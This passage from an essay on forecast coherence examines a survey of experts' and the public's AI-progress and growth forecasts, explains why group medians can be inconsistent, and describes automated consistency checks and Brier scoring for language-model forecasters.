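Karger and colleagues asked for both kinds of forecast, overall and by scenario, so their survey allows a direct test. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030:

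- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their forecasts of annual GDP growth to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the respective scenarios. Weighted by these probabilities, the forecasts average 2.5%, which matches the economists' overall forecast. The table repeats the calculation for 2050.

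| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% |

The AI experts' average uses their median probabilities of 30%, 50% and 15%, scaled up to add to 100%. The economists' labor force forecasts also pass the test. They expect 61.5%, 60.7% or 59.3% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, depending on the scenario. The weighted average of these figures is 60.8%, and their overall forecast is 61.0%.

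Only the AI experts' growth forecast for 2050 is far from the weighted average. Changing the weights would not easily close the gap. Even with no chance of rapid progress, the slow scenario would need a probability of 71% to bring the average down to 3.0%, but three-quarters of the AI experts gave it 60% or less.

This still doesn't prove that any AI expert was incoherent. The rule about weighted averages holds for means, but Karger and colleagues asked for medians. If someone gives a 60% chance of slow progress with 2% growth and a 40% chance of rapid progress with 10% growth, their mean is 5.2%, but their median is 2%, because 2% growth has a 60% chance. To be coherent, an overall median only has to lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians, and 3.0% does.

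Karger and colleagues also checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added to one and whether their scenario forecasts were compatible with their overall forecast. They invited participants whose answers failed either check to revise them. The gap among AI experts therefore probably comes from the use of medians, both within each person's forecast and across the group.

The economists' scenario forecasts explain why they expect growth barely above the recent 2.4% despite giving a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. They expect only modest extra growth even when AI progresses fast. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned that electricity, cars and computers took decades to affect productivity.

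For economists and AI experts together, 95% of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2050 lies within the scenarios and 5% between them, so knowing how fast AI will progress by 2030 would remove little of the uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will arrive. However, they counted any growth above 10% as 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating. A forecast of 30% growth therefore counts the same as one of 10%, so the result captures little of any disagreement over explosive growth.

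### Coherent people, incoherent medians

Medians can clash even if every forecaster is perfectly coherent. Let A be the event that AI automates AI research, and B the event that growth then exceeds 30%. Three forecasters give these probabilities:

| Forecaster | A | B, if A happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

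The probabilities in each forecaster's row multiply correctly, but the medians in the bottom row don't, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the median for both events is 0.16. Each column's median comes from a different forecaster, so the bottom row doesn't represent any one person's beliefs.

In the scenario forecasts from Karger and colleagues, the public's median probabilities are 30%, 45% and 19%, which add to 94%, although each person's probabilities are supposed to add to 100%. Averages avoid this problem, which is why the economists' average probabilities do add to 100%. But averaged conditional forecasts can still be inconsistent. In the example, the probabilities of A and of B if A happens both average 0.5, while the probability that both events happen averages 0.22. The group's coherent conditional probability is therefore 0.22 divided by 0.5, or 0.44. It is lower than 0.5 because the first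 forecaster, who is the most confident that B would follow A, thinks A is unlikely and so gets less weight.

Survey organisers can avoid most of these clashes by calculating the quantity of interest for each respondent before taking the median. The expert panel's date of 2057 is an approximation because it combines two medians. The Institute could replace it with the median of the experts' individual unconditional dates.

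### Can a program check the answers?

Checking forecasts by hand takes time, and someone has to notice which questions are related. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, describes a way to automate this for language models' forecasts. The program starts from one question and generates logically related ones, such as its opposite or a combination of two events. It then asks the forecasting model each question separately and tests whether the answers satisfy the rule that connects them.

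Following de Finetti, Paleka and colleagues measure the severity of a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from betting against the answers. The same calculation shows how to repair the answers. Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite. These answers correspond to odds of 7 to 3 and 1 to 1 on the event. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the repaired odds are the geometric mean of the two, about 1.53 to 1, which gives 60.4% for the event and 39.6% for its opposite.

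ArbitrageForecaster, a forecaster that repairs its answers in this way, is still not automatically consistent. When it is asked the opposite of a question, it has to generate the opposite of that, which may be worded differently from the original question and get a different answer.

Correcting incoherent forecasts can always improve their accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who gave 60% to automated coding and 60% to its opposite scores 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whatever happens. Changing both to 50% would lower the score to 0.50 in either case. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. But a forecaster who gives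 1% and 99% is also coherent, and scores 1.96 if the event given 1% happens.

Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. This is useful for long-range forecasts, because a prediction about 2050 can't be scored for decades, but its consistency can be checked in minutes. However, the correlation may mean only that more capable models are better at both, and it comes from questions with much shorter horizons than those about the arrival of AGI.

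Correcting human forecasters' inconsistent answers seems to change group forecasts little. Karger and colleagues found only small differences between their results before and after participants revised such answers. No one has checked the much larger gap in the AI Impacts surveys this way, because that would require asking the same respondents both questions, then asking those whose dates conflict which date they would change.
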